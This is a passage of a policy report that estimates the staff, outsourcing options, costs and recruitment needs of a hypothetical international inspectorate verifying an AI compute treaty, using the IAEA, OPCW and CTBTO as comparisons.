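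The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they still have to test the design in practice. They estimate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits of data per second in the answers its models send to users, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The recorder works only if data has no other way out of the building, so data-center engineers would still have to look for hidden cables and transmitters.

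Installing the recorders would temporarily increase the workload. If three engineers needed ten days at each of 550 sites, installation would take 16,500 person-days, three-quarters as much as a year of twice-yearly visits.

### Estimated savings by role

The ranges below are this report's judgment. They compare the staff needed in an ordinary year with the staff needed to do the same checks without the new tools. The third column assumes that secure chips and recorders are widespread and that both sides trust them, which is unlikely before the early 2030s.

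| Role | Saving with current tools | Saving with new hardware | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | 30–50% | 50–70% | Agents read logs and code first |
| Data-center engineers, including repair technicians | 0–10% | 20–45% | Most of the saving comes from fewer visits |
| Hardware-security engineers | 10–20% | 0–20% | Proofs shorten reviews, but new devices need more of them |
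| Cryptographers and other security engineers | 10–25% | 0–20% | AI helps check protocols, but there are more systems to protect |
| Arms-control and intelligence analysts | 25–40% | 30–45% | Software does most of the first look |
| Lawyers and negotiators | 5–10% | 5–10% | AI drafts and searches documents, but people negotiate |
| Translators and other support staff | 20–40% | 20–40% | Much of the paperwork is routine |

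The range for data-center engineers comes from the maintenance example. Shorter visits save 10% after accounting for repairs. If trusted equipment also let members accept one visit a year instead of two, fieldwork would fall to 12,100 person-days, a saving of 45%. The saving would be much larger if the equipment replaced monthly visits or resident inspectors, but most of that saving would come from a political decision to accept less human presence.

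An estimate based on the IAEA's ratios should use the lower end of the range for field staff, because the agency's 10.5 field days per site already reflect its cameras, seals and lighter schedules. Subtracting those savings would count them twice. The percentages also don't apply to the small core teams that an inspectorate needs whatever its workload. If one lawyer and one analyst must always be on call, AI can't reduce the number of shifts, even if it makes them easier.

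A prudent plan would assume no staff savings for the first year or two, while inspectors still worked largely by hand. The hardware-security and cryptography teams might need to be 25% to 50% larger than usual until both governments had examined the new software and devices.

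## Tasks that outside bodies could do

People outside the inspectorate could do some of the work that software can't. Existing inspection bodies already share work this way. Sharing work reduces the number of permanent posts, but somebody still has to pay for it, and a rival government may not trust the people who do it.

### A test for outsourcing

Four questions settle most cases:

- **Can the inspectorate check the result?** It can check a laboratory's report on a chip by asking another laboratory to examine the same chip. It has no such check on a judgment that a country is probably complying.
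- **Does the task expose secrets?** A technician who repairs a camera learns little, while an engineer who re-runs part of a training job handles the model itself.
- **Does the contractor depend on the inspected party?** A company that sells chips to a data center has a reason not to accuse its owner.
- **Is the need constant or occasional?** Specialists who examine ten suspicious chips a year would be idle most of the time as permanent staff. If there are cameras to seal every week, the inspectorate may as well employ the people who seal them.

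Checking and secrecy matter most in deciding whether to outsource a task. If the inspectorate can't check the result, or the task exposes a model's parameters, its own staff should do the work even when outsiders are cheaper. Dependence on a contractor is easier to manage, because the inspectorate can sometimes hire two with opposing interests. How often the work is needed mainly determines how many posts outsourcing saves.

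### Laboratories, stations and borrowed experts

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026 for environmental samples such as soil and water. The OPCW had temporarily suspended four of them, so they could not receive real samples. To be designated, a laboratory needs formal accreditation and at least two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests. It must normally take a test every year. Only four laboratories, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, received a C or D between 2023 and 2025.

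According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, an older account of the procedure, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in case they need outside analysis. At least two laboratories then analyse the sample independently. The inspected state can test its own portion, so it can challenge a mistake. Laboratories sign confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW does not publish which ones took part in a particular case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy probably makes it harder for a government to pressure them.

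Judging by their names, about two-thirds of the 29 are defence or military laboratories, and China, Iran, Russia and the United States all have at least one. The OPCW therefore relies on regular tests, and on the difficulty of getting laboratories in different countries to agree on a false result, rather than on every laboratory being neutral.

The IAEA has its own laboratory but also depends on a network of outside laboratories. Three of the 17 capabilities for which it most wanted support in January 2026 concern sample analysis, including quality control across the network and the approval of new laboratories. The IAEA also lists support programmes from 23 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and one from the European Commission. Through these programmes, governments can provide money, equipment, places to train and "cost-free experts", who work for the agency at a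 government's expense.

It makes sense to pay for inspections from the regular budget and use donations mainly for tools, since a donor who paid for visits might want to choose where they happened. But the IAEA is now exploring a fund, or something similar, that could accept contributions from private companies. An AI inspectorate with such a fund could take money from a chipmaker whose factories it inspects.

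The CTBTO outsources the daily running of its network. It reported that 151 stations and 14 laboratories were under contract for testing or continued operation at the end of 2025. The nuclear test-ban treaty makes host countries pay for running the auxiliary earthquake stations, which supplement the main ones. Some developing countries have struggled to do so, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped. Assigning a task to a member state reduces the number of staff the inspectorate needs, but the state may not have the money or the people to do it.

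Member states can also analyse the readings themselves, at national data centres that receive both the raw data and the Vienna staff's results. Under a programme that began in 2022, 17 countries have set up or revived a centre. In 2025 the CTBTO installed equipment at ten centres and held 24 training events and technical meetings, attended by about 560 people, including station operators. An AI inspectorate that wanted smaller members to check its findings would need staff to provide similar equipment and training.

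The CTBTO also has to maintain its roster constantly. In late 2025, every inspector on it had to pass two timed tests to remain available. The inspection division looks after about seven times as many roster members and trainees as it has staff.

### Which AI tasks suit outsiders

The table applies the test to the main tasks under an AI treaty.

| Task | Can the inspectorate check the result? | Secrets exposed | Need | Best arrangement |
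|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take suspicious chips apart | Yes, by comparing laboratories | Chip design | Occasional | Several laboratories |
| Design cryptographic methods | Yes, anyone can look for flaws | Few, if the design is public | Mostly early | Open review |
| Install and repair devices | Yes, with tests and seals | Building layout | Constant | Contractors, with inspectors applying the seals |
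| Audit sales and shipping records | Yes, by repeating a sample | Customers and prices | Constant | Auditors under supervision |
| Carry out challenge inspections | Partly | Possibly many | Occasional | Permanent first team, then a roster |
| Approve training runs | Only with a second reader | Code and methods | Constant | Inside |
| Choose where and when to inspect | No | The inspection plan | Constant | Inside |
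| Store logs and footage | Partly | Almost everything | Constant | Inside |
| Judge compliance | No | All the evidence | Constant | Inside |

**Chip forensics.** Several laboratories could examine the same suspicious chip. They couldn't divide it like a soil sample, and cutting it open would destroy it, but they could take turns scanning and testing it and leave the cutting until last. If three laboratories each missed a hidden alteration 20% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time.

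Giving each laboratory a different chip from the same batch would be quicker but a much weaker check. If one chip in ten had been altered, a set of three would include an altered one only 27% of the time. The inspectorate should also measure how often the laboratories are wrong by sending them some chips it knows are genuine and others it has altered.

Using outside laboratories to examine chips would save the inspectorate few posts. If inspectors sent 100 chips a year for examination and each took 20 person-days, an in-house laboratory would need ten people working 200 days a year. If three outside laboratories each examined every chip, they would need 30 people in total. The inspectorate might still need five specialists to judge the reports, plus the equivalent of 2.5 people for shipping, custody and comparison, at five person-days per chip. It would therefore save only 2.5 posts compared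 with running its own laboratory. The better reason to use outside laboratories is that an American one and a Chinese one could reach the same finding separately.

**Cryptography.** Open review suits cryptography because a good design should remain secure even when an attacker knows how it works. The US government chose its AES encryption standard through a public contest with 15 candidates. Cryptographers around the world spent about two years looking for weaknesses, and two Belgians designed the winner.

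An AI inspectorate could publish its protocols in the same way and pay rewards to people who find flaws. It would lose little secrecy, because rival governments would examine the designs anyway. It would have to keep the secret keys and alarm thresholds to itself. It would also need engineers to confirm that the devices in data centers match the published design.

**Surge teams.** The need for challenge inspections is irregular, so a roster is attractive. In the earlier example, each inspection took ten people seven days. Suppose three are permanent staff who arrive within the draft treaty's 24-hour limit, and seven come from the roster. At 20 inspections a year, the most the draft allows in any one country, the roster would supply 980 person-days. That is the work of 98 people serving ten days each, or about 19 permanent inspectors with 52 field days each.

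The roster would need 196 members if only half were available when called. Training each member for five days a year would take 980 person-days, the same as the inspections. In a year with few inspections, members would spend far more time training than inspecting.

Governments would also have to accept the members in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only designated inspectors and their assistants may carry out verification. A state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and doesn't have to give a reason. After receiving notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, or the accused state could delay a 24-hour inspection by objecting to the experts. Even then, a state could reject the best specialists years before any dispute, so the roster would need more than one person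 with each rare skill.

Some work should stay inside the inspectorate. Random visits lose most of their value if a contractor reveals the next date, so only a few permanent staff should handle inspection plans. The inspectorate should also store its own logs and footage. Renting storage from a cloud company would be convenient, but that company may own some of the data centers in the footage. Outside experts can explain a strange power reading or test a theory about it, but neither contractors nor software should decide whether to accuse a state.

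### Contractors who work for the inspected companies

The OPCW can find many of its chemists in government laboratories, but an engineer who can read the code for an advanced training run probably works for a company that the treaty would inspect, or for one of its suppliers.

A waiting period between jobs would reduce the conflict of interest but make the engineer's knowledge less current. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put AI's cycles of change at 6 to 24 months, so a two-year wait would span one to four cycles. An engineer from a competing company would have current knowledge and a motive to inspect thoroughly, but might take the inspected company's methods back to their employer. University researchers are less directly involved, though some have company funding or hope for a company job. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids inspectors to do business for personal profit in the country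 they are inspecting. An AI body would also need rules about shares, consulting and future jobs.

**Chipmakers** know what a genuine chip should look like and have the design files and test equipment. The CTBTO relies on equipment manufacturers in a similar way, and in 2025 they did preventive maintenance at at least 14 of its stations. But those manufacturers sell to the CTBTO, whereas a chipmaker earns its money from the data centers under inspection. A chipmaker would also have to report security flaws in its own product. Chipmakers could safely supply reference chips and testing tools, but the final report should come from a laboratory with no stake in their sales.

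**Cloud companies** have technicians near many of the sites and understand power, cooling and cabling. They could restart a failed sensor the same day, much as the CTBTO's local operators do. But they have a severe conflict of interest, because they would own many of the monitored sites and some have invested in AI developers (Amazon and Google in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI). A sensor inside a data center may also be the only record of what happened there, whereas a dishonest operator at one CTBTO station can't easily hide an explosion that other stations detect. Cloud companies' technicians should therefore work on the sensors only while an inspector watches or a camera records them, and should never have the keys that protect the readings.

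**Commercial auditors** already check inventories, sample records and follow goods between companies, so they would be well suited to tracing chips. They have offices in many countries and could add people quickly during the first registration. But they have a conflict of interest, because they sell services to the same chip and cloud companies. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, while approving accounts that hid large debts. The inspectorate should choose and pay the auditors itself, change them regularly and exclude firms that also advise the inspected company.

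**Nonprofit evaluators** have some of the rarest skills, since they already test advanced models, and they have no competing model to sell. But the evaluators now working inside AI companies depend on those companies for access. A treaty could remove much of that dependence by giving evaluators a legal right to enter. It would not change who funds them or where their staff hope to work next, and China might regard an American nonprofit as part of the American side. Evaluators could design tests and train inspectors with little risk, but they should examine a company's models only alongside permanent staff.

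Governments could also lend specialists, though relying on one government creates its own problem. In June 2026 experts told Defense One that the IAEA would have enough technical expertise to make renewed inspections in Iran work, but only if US nuclear security professionals took part. The article doesn't explain which skills the agency would lack without them. Its most detailed criticism is of the American negotiators, whom Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association accused of missing diplomatic opportunities through technical incompetence. The article is therefore better evidence that negotiating a good agreement requires specialists than that the IAEA can't inspect without Americans.

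Even so, the case shows the risk of depending on borrowed experts. The United States had bombed two of Iran's enrichment sites a year earlier, so Iran had reason to distrust American specialists. In March 2026 the State Department was also pressing the IAEA to reconsider what it pays inspectors and other staff. For an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the obvious sources of borrowed experts, but they would also be the parties most likely to accuse each other. The inspectorate should have at least two national sources for each rare skill, and enough permanent specialists to continue if one government withdraws its experts.

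### The staff that outsourcing still needs

In 2025 the CTBTO committed about $96 million to purchases and contracts, while its total spending was about $158 million. Its staff had to choose suppliers, write the terms and check what arrived, which takes technical judgment. For example, the communications contractor missed its target of 99.5% availability, but the figure rises to 99.6% if sites with long power cuts or maintenance work are left out. CTBTO staff have to decide which failures were the contractor's fault.

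Laboratories need checking too. In one recent OPCW proficiency test, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the results, according to OPCW (2026). Another 30 laboratories took part. Laboratories get 15 days to analyse the samples and report, says a scientist in *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, by Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory. If five people worked throughout at each of the 30, the test took 2,250 person-days, or more than 11 full-time jobs for a year. The OPCW's staff numbers include none of that time.

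The next table roughly estimates the savings for an AI inspectorate. The outside shares are assumptions based on the test above. The last column also assumes that every five full-time outsiders need one permanent employee to manage them and check their work.

| Role | Work that could go outside | Permanent posts left from every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | 10% | 92 |
| Data-center engineers | 25% | 80 |
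| Hardware-security engineers | 30% | 76 |
| Cryptographers and other security engineers | 40% | 68 |
| Arms-control and intelligence analysts | 5% | 96 |
| Lawyers and negotiators | 10% | 92 |
| Translators, trainers and other support staff | 50% | 60 |

These percentages apply to the posts that remain after automation, and only if the inspectorate is fairly large. If it had only five cryptographers, for example, outsourcing 40% of their work would leave three people to judge designs that two governments might spend years trying to break.

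Outsourcing too much would also leave the inspectorate unable to settle disagreements. If one laboratory found a hidden circuit and another found nothing, a body with no hardware engineers could only choose whom to believe or pay for a third opinion. The OPCW keeps its own analytical chemists and a portable laboratory, even though it can call on a worldwide network of laboratories. It brings in outside trainers for some courses, but it has turned to its own former inspectors to replace lost experience.

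## Three worked estimates by role

Estimates of the size of an AI inspectorate can differ more than fiftyfold for the same number of sites, depending on the method of calculation. The headcounts below are this report's own calculations, based on assumptions because no AI inspectorate exists to provide real figures.

### Three methods for 300 sites

The table gives three estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a hypothetical treaty covering 300 sites. The first applies the IAEA's ratio of sites to inspectors, the second assumes a fixed programme of visits, and the third assumes inspectors are constantly present.

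| Method | Time on site, per site each year | Days on site per inspector each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA ratio | 10.5 person-days | 52 | 60 |
| Four visits by four people for five days | 80 person-days | 52 | 460 |
| The same visits, if the five days include travel | 80 person-days | 100 | 240 |
| Two people at all hours | 2,190 shifts | 206 | 3,200 |

With as many support staff per inspector as the IAEA has, the 60 inspectors would belong to an organisation of about 190 people, or 220 with central administration. The figure of 3,200 covers only the shifts themselves. Supervisors, rotation and cover for long absences would raise it to about 5,500.

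Most of the difference comes from how long inspectors spend at each site. Keeping two inspectors on site around the clock takes 209 times as much inspector time as the IAEA spends at an average nuclear site. The number of inspectors rises only 53-fold, because resident inspectors hardly travel and each can work about four times as many days on site.

The IAEA ratio would suit a treaty that limited only the number of chips, among states that mostly believed each other's declarations. Of the three example agreements, the Middle agreement comes closest to this, but its inspectors would also have to check workloads, as well as seals on equipment that operators keep repairing, so a programme of visits is a safer basis for the estimate. The Narrow agreement's two members are rivals, so it needs more frequent visits and perhaps a constant presence at a few of the largest sites.

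The Broad agreement is the hardest to find a verification method for. A site could easily break the low training limit between visits, so visits alone can't enforce it. Keeping inspectors at all 900 data centers at all times would take about 16,400 inspectors, nearly 60 times as many as the IAEA regularly deploys. The estimate below assumes instead that trusted equipment, some of which doesn't exist yet, records what the chips do, machine-learning engineers check the records, and visiting teams check the equipment.

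### The assumptions

The site counts, which include chip plants and stores, are 90 for the Narrow agreement (80 of them data centers), 550 for the Middle (500 data centers) and 1,000 for the Broad (900 data centers). Each visit takes four people five days, or 20 person-days. Inspectors visit each site four times a year under the Narrow agreement and twice a year under the other two.

Each team has three data-center engineers and one other specialist, who is a machine-learning engineer on half the visits and a hardware-security engineer on the rest. People have 52 field days a year for visits and 200 working days for other work. The next table lists the remaining assumptions.

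| Role | Core team | Person-days per visit | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | 20 | 2.5 | 20 days a year per data center (40 under Broad), plus six days per training application, with 100 applications a year (1,000 under Broad) |
| Chip and hardware-security engineers | 20 | 2.5 | 20 days per suspicious chip, with one such chip a year for every five sites |
| Data-center engineers | 20 | 15 | None |
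| Cryptographers and security engineers | 40 | 0 | Two days a year per site |
| Arms-control and intelligence analysts | 20 | 0 | 15 analysts each for the United States and China and half an analyst for each other member; one per 20 sites to trace chips; 5, 10 or 150 to search for hidden sites |
| Legal, language, logistics and IT staff | – | 0 | One for every two specialists |

The Middle agreement is assumed to have 60 members and the Broad agreement 190. The 150 analysts under the Broad agreement would search for sites down to about 1 megawatt, and smaller sites would have to be found by tracing chip sales. The core teams include the first responders for challenge inspections.

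The allowance of one support worker for every two specialists has some basis in existing organisations. The CTBTO has 49 central staff for every 100 verification staff. At the IAEA, information technology, planning and a share of central administration add about 48% to the cost of the other safeguards work.

Machine-learning engineers under the Middle agreement would take part in 1,100 visits a year at an average of 2.5 person-days each, or 2,750 person-days in total. That requires 53 people with 52 field days each. Checking the records of 500 data centers takes another 50 people, training applications take three, and the core team has 20, for a total of 126.

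### Headcounts by role

The main figure in each cell is the central estimate, with the low and high estimates in brackets. The low estimate halves every visit rate, workload and core team. The high estimate triples the visit rates, because negotiators could easily settle on monthly visits, and doubles the workloads and core teams. The site counts are the same in all three estimates. The low and high estimates assume that every other input is wrong in the same direction, so if the site counts are right, the true number would probably be well inside the range.

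| Role | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | 50 (25–115) | 125 (65–305) | 325 (165–750) |
| Chip and hardware-security engineers | 40 (20–95) | 85 (40–220) | 135 (70–370) |
| Data-center engineers | 125 (60–350) | 335 (170–990) | 595 (300–1,770) |
| Cryptographers and security engineers | 40 (20–80) | 45 (25–90) | 50 (25–100) |
| Arms-control and intelligence analysts | 60 (30–120) | 115 (60–235) | 345 (170–690) |
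| Legal, language, logistics and IT staff | 155 (80–380) | 355 (175–920) | 725 (365–1,840) |
| **Total before savings** | **470 (235–1,140)** | **1,060 (530–2,760)** | **2,180 (1,090–5,510)** |
| **After automation** | **395 (200–970)** | **875 (435–2,290)** | **1,720 (860–4,420)** |
| **Permanent staff after outsourcing** | **305 (155–745)** | **680 (340–1,765)** | **1,355 (675–3,450)** |

Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The automation row uses the middle of each range of savings from current tools and doesn't reduce the specialist core teams. For both kinds of saving, we assume that lawyers make up a fifth of the last group.

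Data-center engineers are the largest group of specialists in every estimate, although most public discussion of AI oversight concerns experts on models. The number of cryptographers barely changes between agreements. The numbers of machine-learning engineers and analysts grow fastest between the Middle and Broad agreements, because the Broad agreement's lower training limit creates more records to check and its lower threshold creates more buildings to search for.

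Under the Middle agreement, outsourcing would reduce the permanent staff but increase the total workforce. Outside laboratories, contractors and auditors would supply the equivalent of about 245 full-time people, bringing the total to about 925. That is 50 more than without outsourcing, because somebody has to manage the contractors and check their work.

The Narrow figures treat the two national teams as one organisation. If the United States and China each insisted on its own full set of core teams, they would need another 120 specialists and 60 support staff before savings. The total would rise from 470 to about 650 for the same number of sites.

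None of the totals includes evaluators who study the models themselves. The earlier example, with five developers, would add about 25 machine-learning specialists.

### Comparison with existing organisations

The Middle agreement's 680 permanent staff are fewer than the 848 in the IAEA's safeguards department, which covers more than twice as many sites. The Broad agreement's 1,355 are more than the department has, even if its share of central administration is counted, which brings it to about 1,025. The IAEA relies on outside help, so its staff counts understate the work involved.

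With 305 people, the organisation for the Narrow agreement would be slightly smaller than the CTBTO. But in 1988 the American agency that inspected Soviet missile sites had about 300 government employees. If the Soviet side had a similar number, the two rivals together needed about 600 people to verify a missile treaty. The Narrow total before savings, 470, may therefore be a better guide than 305.

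Another check on the role-by-role totals is to multiply the number of field inspectors by an existing body's staffing ratio. The visits alone take 138 inspectors under the Narrow agreement, 423 under the Middle and 769 under the Broad. At 3.7 staff per inspector, the IAEA's ratio when central administration is included, the totals would be about 510, 1,570 and 2,850. The role-by-role totals are 9%, 32% and 23% lower than these.

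A lower ratio makes some sense, because the Middle agreement allows 40 field days per site, compared with the IAEA's average of 10.5. Longer visits require more inspectors but not more lawyers or country analysts. However, the list of roles may leave out people a real organisation would need, such as middle managers and staff who prepare equipment between trips. The central estimates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

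Public bodies that oversee AI examine models and documents, not thousands of server racks, so they are a useful comparison for the machine-learning engineers but not for the whole inspectorate. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 by mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity.

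In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand access to advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that would use this power. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people. If all 38 were additional to the existing staff, the office would have about 180 people.

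Experts have called for larger numbers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 in total to implement the law, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

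After automation and outsourcing, the Narrow, Middle and Broad agreements would need about 34, 77 and 187 machine-learning engineers on permanent staff. The Narrow number is close to the size of the EU's safety unit. Britain's AI Security Institute has grown to over 100 technical staff, according to its parent department, DSIT, and the Broad inspectorate would need nearly twice as many. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies in the field employ about 5,000 researchers.

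### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the Middle agreement and ranks the changes by their effect on its 680 permanent staff.

| Rank | Assumption | Change | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant presence | From none to two people at all hours at every data center | 680 → 11,700 |
| 2 | Visits to each site | From one a year to twelve | 475 → 2,725 |
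| 3 | Inspection threshold | From 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000 | 305 → 1,790 |
| 4 | Data centers above the threshold | From 250 to 940 | 455 → 1,070 |
| 5 | Automation | From none to widespread trusted hardware | 825 → 585 |
| 6 | Field days per inspector | From 52 to 100 | 680 → 480 |
| 7 | Outsourcing | From none to the assumed shares | 875 → 680 |

Negotiators would decide the first three, and better satellite data could narrow the fourth. Automation ranks low partly because visits stay fixed at two a year.

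Constant presence could be limited to some sites. Resident teams at ten very large data centers would need about 180 inspectors and 45 permanent support staff. That would increase the Middle inspectorate by a third, to about 905, and the Narrow inspectorate by nearly three-quarters, from 305 to about 530.

Lowering the threshold to 1,000 H100-equivalents would add about 1,100 data centers and raise the number of analysts searching for hidden sites from 10 to 150 before savings. The calculation assumes that small sites take as long to visit as large ones. If a team could finish a small site in four days, the extra fieldwork would fall by about a fifth.

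Some assumptions multiply each other's effect on staffing. A treaty with a low inspection threshold would often also have a low training limit, and so need more frequent checks. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 and visiting every site monthly would together require about 7,900 permanent staff, whereas adding their separate effects to the original 680 would give only about 3,800.

For the Broad agreement, the search for hidden sites could need more than twice as many people as the rest of the inspectorate. If members wanted analysts to look for sites as small as 0.1 megawatts, the first look and follow-up would take about 5,000 people for a year, before savings.

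### The first years

The headcounts above are for an ordinary year, but the inspectorate would need a different mix of people at the start. Engineers first have to choose and vet the equipment, and installers then have to fit it, before routine visits can consist mainly of checking seals and footage. The next table shows one way staffing could change over time under the Middle agreement, including contractors.

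| People at work | Year before the treaty takes effect | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at headquarters and in laboratories | 130 | 210 | 210 | 145 |
| Installers | 0 | 70 | 105 | 0 |
| Trained visiting inspectors, at year's end | 100 | 290 | 425 | 380 |
| Analysts | 60 | 115 | 115 | 85 |
| Support staff | 145 | 345 | 430 | 265 |
| **Total** | **435** | **1,030** | **1,285** | **875** |

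In this example, the hardware-security and cryptography teams at headquarters are 50% larger than usual until Year 5, and automation saves nothing before then. Installers fit 40 cameras, sensors and other devices at each site in the first year, at half a day per device. Each installer spends 155 days a year on site. Network recorders are ready in the third year and take three engineers ten days per site. By Year 5, repairs are part of the ordinary workload.

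The total peaks at 1,285, nearly 50% more than in Year 5. A treaty body that hired everyone permanently would have to dismiss hundreds of people within two years. It would be better to hire the installers on short contracts and have inspectors seal each device.

Routine inspectors arrive later because they take time to train. The table assumes that four classes of 25 finish training every six months, or 200 people in a full year, and that 11% of inspectors leave each year. It leaves out the people still in training, who would number about 100 at any time. With the same departure rate, an inspectorate that trained only 22 people a year, as the IAEA recently has, could never grow beyond 200, because 22 would then be leaving each year.

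A first count would probably take longer than a routine visit. If it took 40 person-days per site, counting all 550 sites would require 22,000 person-days, as much as a normal year of inspections. But the inspectorate would have only 100 trained inspectors at the start of Year 1 and 290 at the end, enough to count about 250 sites that year, so it should start with the largest. Roughly 90 data centers worldwide have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and by the earlier estimates they hold about 55% of all AI compute.

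The Broad agreement would have an even larger backlog. Besides making the first counts, inspectors would have to supervise the removal of chips from small clusters, which would occupy at least 256 people for the first 120 days. Auditors and national officials could do much of this work, but the inspectorate would still need people to supervise and check it.

Recruiting specialists quickly may be as hard as training inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in late 2023, took up to two and a half years to pass 100 technical staff. At that rate, about 40 a year, the Middle inspectorate would take more than six years to hire the 255 machine-learning, hardware-security and cryptography specialists it is estimated to need before savings.

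The EU's experience also suggests that money isn't the only obstacle to hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how slow recruitment, administrative requirements, and pressure to balance staff from different member states delayed even the appointment of leaders at the European Commission. A treaty body would face similar pressure over nationality, and its members might also suspect one another's candidates of spying.

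Security vetting could cause further delay. Britain's AI Security Institute normally expects applicants to have lived in the country for the past five years, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. An inspectorate that recruited worldwide could not use that rule and would depend partly on checks by the candidates' own governments.

Former inspectors could teach the first classes. The OPCW's seven-year limit on service regularly forces experienced people to leave, and some of them would know how to enter a company's premises, protect its secrets and write a report that diplomats can use. However, the treaty body would have to compete with the OPCW for them. In March 2025 the OPCW widened its power to rehire, so that in exceptional cases it can also offer another seven-year term to people in other time-limited jobs.

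### Pay and payroll

International inspectors are paid well, but far less than leading AI engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior machine-learning engineers' pay for work on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Recent job advertisements support the range for inspectors. In 2026, the OPCW offered inspectors at grade P-3, a middle professional grade, an estimated $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. A 2025 OPCW advertisement offered $10,501 a month, or $126,000 a year, for a job one grade higher. The OPCW listed pay of $6,942 a month, or $83,000 a year, for a P-2 job in the office that supports member states' meetings.

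The range of $500,000 to $3 million is probably what the most sought-after engineers earn, and may include company shares. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical jobs, mostly in Europe, and found a smaller gap.

| Employer | Base salary for senior technical jobs |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
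| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some jobs above $724,000 |

The company figures exclude shares, which can be worth a great deal. An inspectorate might not need to match company pay, since METR and the British institute both recruit capable engineers for less. But its engineers would have to travel often, accept limits on their later jobs and perhaps live under restrictions after reading secret code. A contract like the one the OPCW gives inspectors, which lasts two years with the first six months on probation, would make the offer less attractive.

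The next table estimates the annual payroll for permanent staff after automation and outsourcing. It assumes $105,000 a year for each specialist and $83,000 for each support worker, and varies only the machine-learning engineers' pay.

| Pay per machine-learning engineer | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105,000 (OPCW inspector) | $30 million | $67 million | $134 million |
| $175,000 (top of the UK range) | $33 million | $73 million | $147 million |
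| $340,000 (top of METR's range) | $38 million | $85 million | $178 million |
| $500,000 (low end for frontier engineers) | $44 million | $98 million | $208 million |
| $3 million (high end) | $129 million | $290 million | $677 million |

Paying machine-learning engineers as much as METR's best-paid technical staff would increase the Middle payroll by about 27%. Hardware-security engineers and cryptographers also have well-paid alternatives, and paying them the same salary too would bring the payroll to about $106 million. Even that is only about 3% of the price of the chips in one site with 100,000 H100s, based on the price of $500,000 for 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues report.

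Payroll is only part of the cost. The table excludes employers' pension contributions, relocation, travel and equipment. The 245 or so outsiders working on the Middle agreement would cost another $37 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. The inspectorate would also need computing power to re-run workloads. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Office still has no clear plan for getting enough computing power to test advanced models.

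A large premium for one profession could cause resentment, because a junior machine-learning engineer might earn more than the head of an inspection team. Britain's AI Security Institute gets around its civil-service pay scale by adding a technical allowance to a normal salary. At its highest listed level, it pays a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. It makes pension contributions on the base salary only, so the allowance costs less than an equal rise in base pay. An allowance of the same proportion would raise an OPCW inspector's $105,000 to about $204,000, just inside METR's range.

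Members would also have to pay their contributions on time. The OPCW had 32 member states in arrears when it approved its 2026 budget. It aims to keep €8–9 million in reserve for such gaps, enough for five or six weeks of spending. An AI inspectorate should probably hold more, because engineers with offers from industry are unlikely to stay through months of uncertain pay.
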